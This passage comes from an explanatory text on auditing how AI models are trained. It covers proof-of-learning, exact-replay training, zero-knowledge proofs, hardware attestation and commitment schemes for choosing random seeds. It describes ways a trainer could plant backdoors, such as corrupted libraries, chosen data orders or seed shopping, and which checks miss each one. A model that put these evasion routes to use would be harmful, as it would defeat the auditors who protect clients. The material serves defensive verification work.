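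A broader proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would also check the hyperparameters and training code. The checks would run on a cluster that both parties trust and that cannot communicate with the outside world, so the trainer would not have to reveal secrets. Choi and colleagues say this work defines the larger problem without solving it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant to cheating as unsolved problems.

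### Removing the hardware differences

If honest repeats matched exactly, the verifier would not need a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact matches by calculating with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after each intermediate step. Rounding removes most small differences, but values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If two machines get 2.4999 and 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

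With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights. The researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their saved weights, then hash the results in pairs until a single value remains. If their final values differ, the two parties work back through the pairs to find the first saved weights that disagree. With 1,024 sets of saved weights, this takes ten rounds. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between the last set that matched and the first that didn't. A trainer who refuses to provide a value fails the audit.

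The auditor still has to repeat the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues expect clients to request this only when they suspect something, which keeps the average cost down. But a client may have no reason to suspect a backdoored model, so auditing some runs at random would be safer.

### Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier confirm, without repeating the computation, that the trainer carried it out correctly. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights and data secret. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce such a proof.

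Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves training steps, takes 22 minutes for one batch of 16 examples on VGG-11, an image network, while Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give about 15 minutes per update. At these speeds, proving a single epoch on 50,000 pictures would take between 33 and 48 days. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update, using batches of 64, for a network with eight layers and 10 million weights, but a language model with 8 billion weights is 800 times larger.

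Proofs for somewhat larger networks may exist, but in October 2026 Liang and colleagues still called a proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" for transformers. Their system instead has the trainer prove the finished model's loss on a piece of text. The auditor chooses the text after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only selected parts of the calculation and none of the training. A model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

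Another option is hardware attestation, in which some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran. This avoids repeating the training, but Srivastava and colleagues noted in 2024 that the protected area slows training, and that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor. The signature also shows only which program ran, so the owner has to know that the program is safe.

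### What a faithful repeat can miss

Repeating every update exactly confirms only that the run followed certain instructions. If the verifier uses the same corrupted library as the trainer, the malicious code will run again and produce the same backdoor. The verifier therefore needs software from an independent, trusted source. The table shows what exact repetition should catch, depending on the software and random numbers the verifier uses. The entries are deductions, not experimental results.

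| Tampering | Same software, trainer's random numbers | Trusted software, trainer's random numbers | Trusted software, jointly chosen seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer secretly changes the agreed settings or code | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Shared library contains malicious loss or dropout code | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Trainer supplies a harmful data order, dropout choices or starting weights as "random" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
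| Trainer tries many seeds and keeps the most useful | Missed | Missed | Prevented |
| Agreed settings are harmful | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row includes the earlier case, in which 20 epochs of fine-tuning wear away a model's safety training. Only someone who reviews the settings or tests the model's behaviour could find the damage.

### Choosing the seed together

The client and trainer can choose the seed together, using the kind of commitment scheme described earlier for several servers. If they simply exchanged numbers and added them, whoever went second could pick a number that gave the total they wanted. With a commitment, the steps are:

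1. The client and trainer agree on the data, code and settings, and record their hashes.
2. The trainer picks a secret number a and sends the client its hash.
3. The client picks a random number b and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer reveals a, and the client checks it against the hash.
5. Both calculate the seed as (a + b) mod M, the remainder after dividing the sum by M.

With M = 100, a = 37 and b = 85, the sum is 122, so the seed is 22. If the client picks b at random, all 100 seeds are equally likely whatever the trainer chose. The client can't steer the result either, because the hash hides a. In practice, the numbers have to be much longer, perhaps 256 bits, because anyone could hash every number from 0 to 99 and see which one matches.

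The trainer learns the seed first and could refuse to reveal *a* if the result is inconvenient. If each refusal led to a new attempt, the trainer could keep refusing until it got a useful seed. The client should therefore treat a refusal as a failed audit.

Choi and colleagues use a simpler scheme, in which the seed is a hash of the dataset combined with a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing even one example changes the whole data order, which makes forging a record much harder. But the trainer can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, and can inspect the order each one produces without training a model. With 50,000 examples and batches of 32, about one of those seeds would put three particular examples in the last batch of an epoch, and probably none would put four there. The scheme therefore leaves the trainer little room to design a data order, but unlike a jointly chosen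 seed, it doesn't rule out seed selection.

A joint seed helps only if the training program uses it. With little computation, the verifier can generate the starting weights and data order from the seed and compare them with the trainer's record. To confirm that the program followed that order, or dropped the units the seed prescribed, the verifier must repeat the updates.
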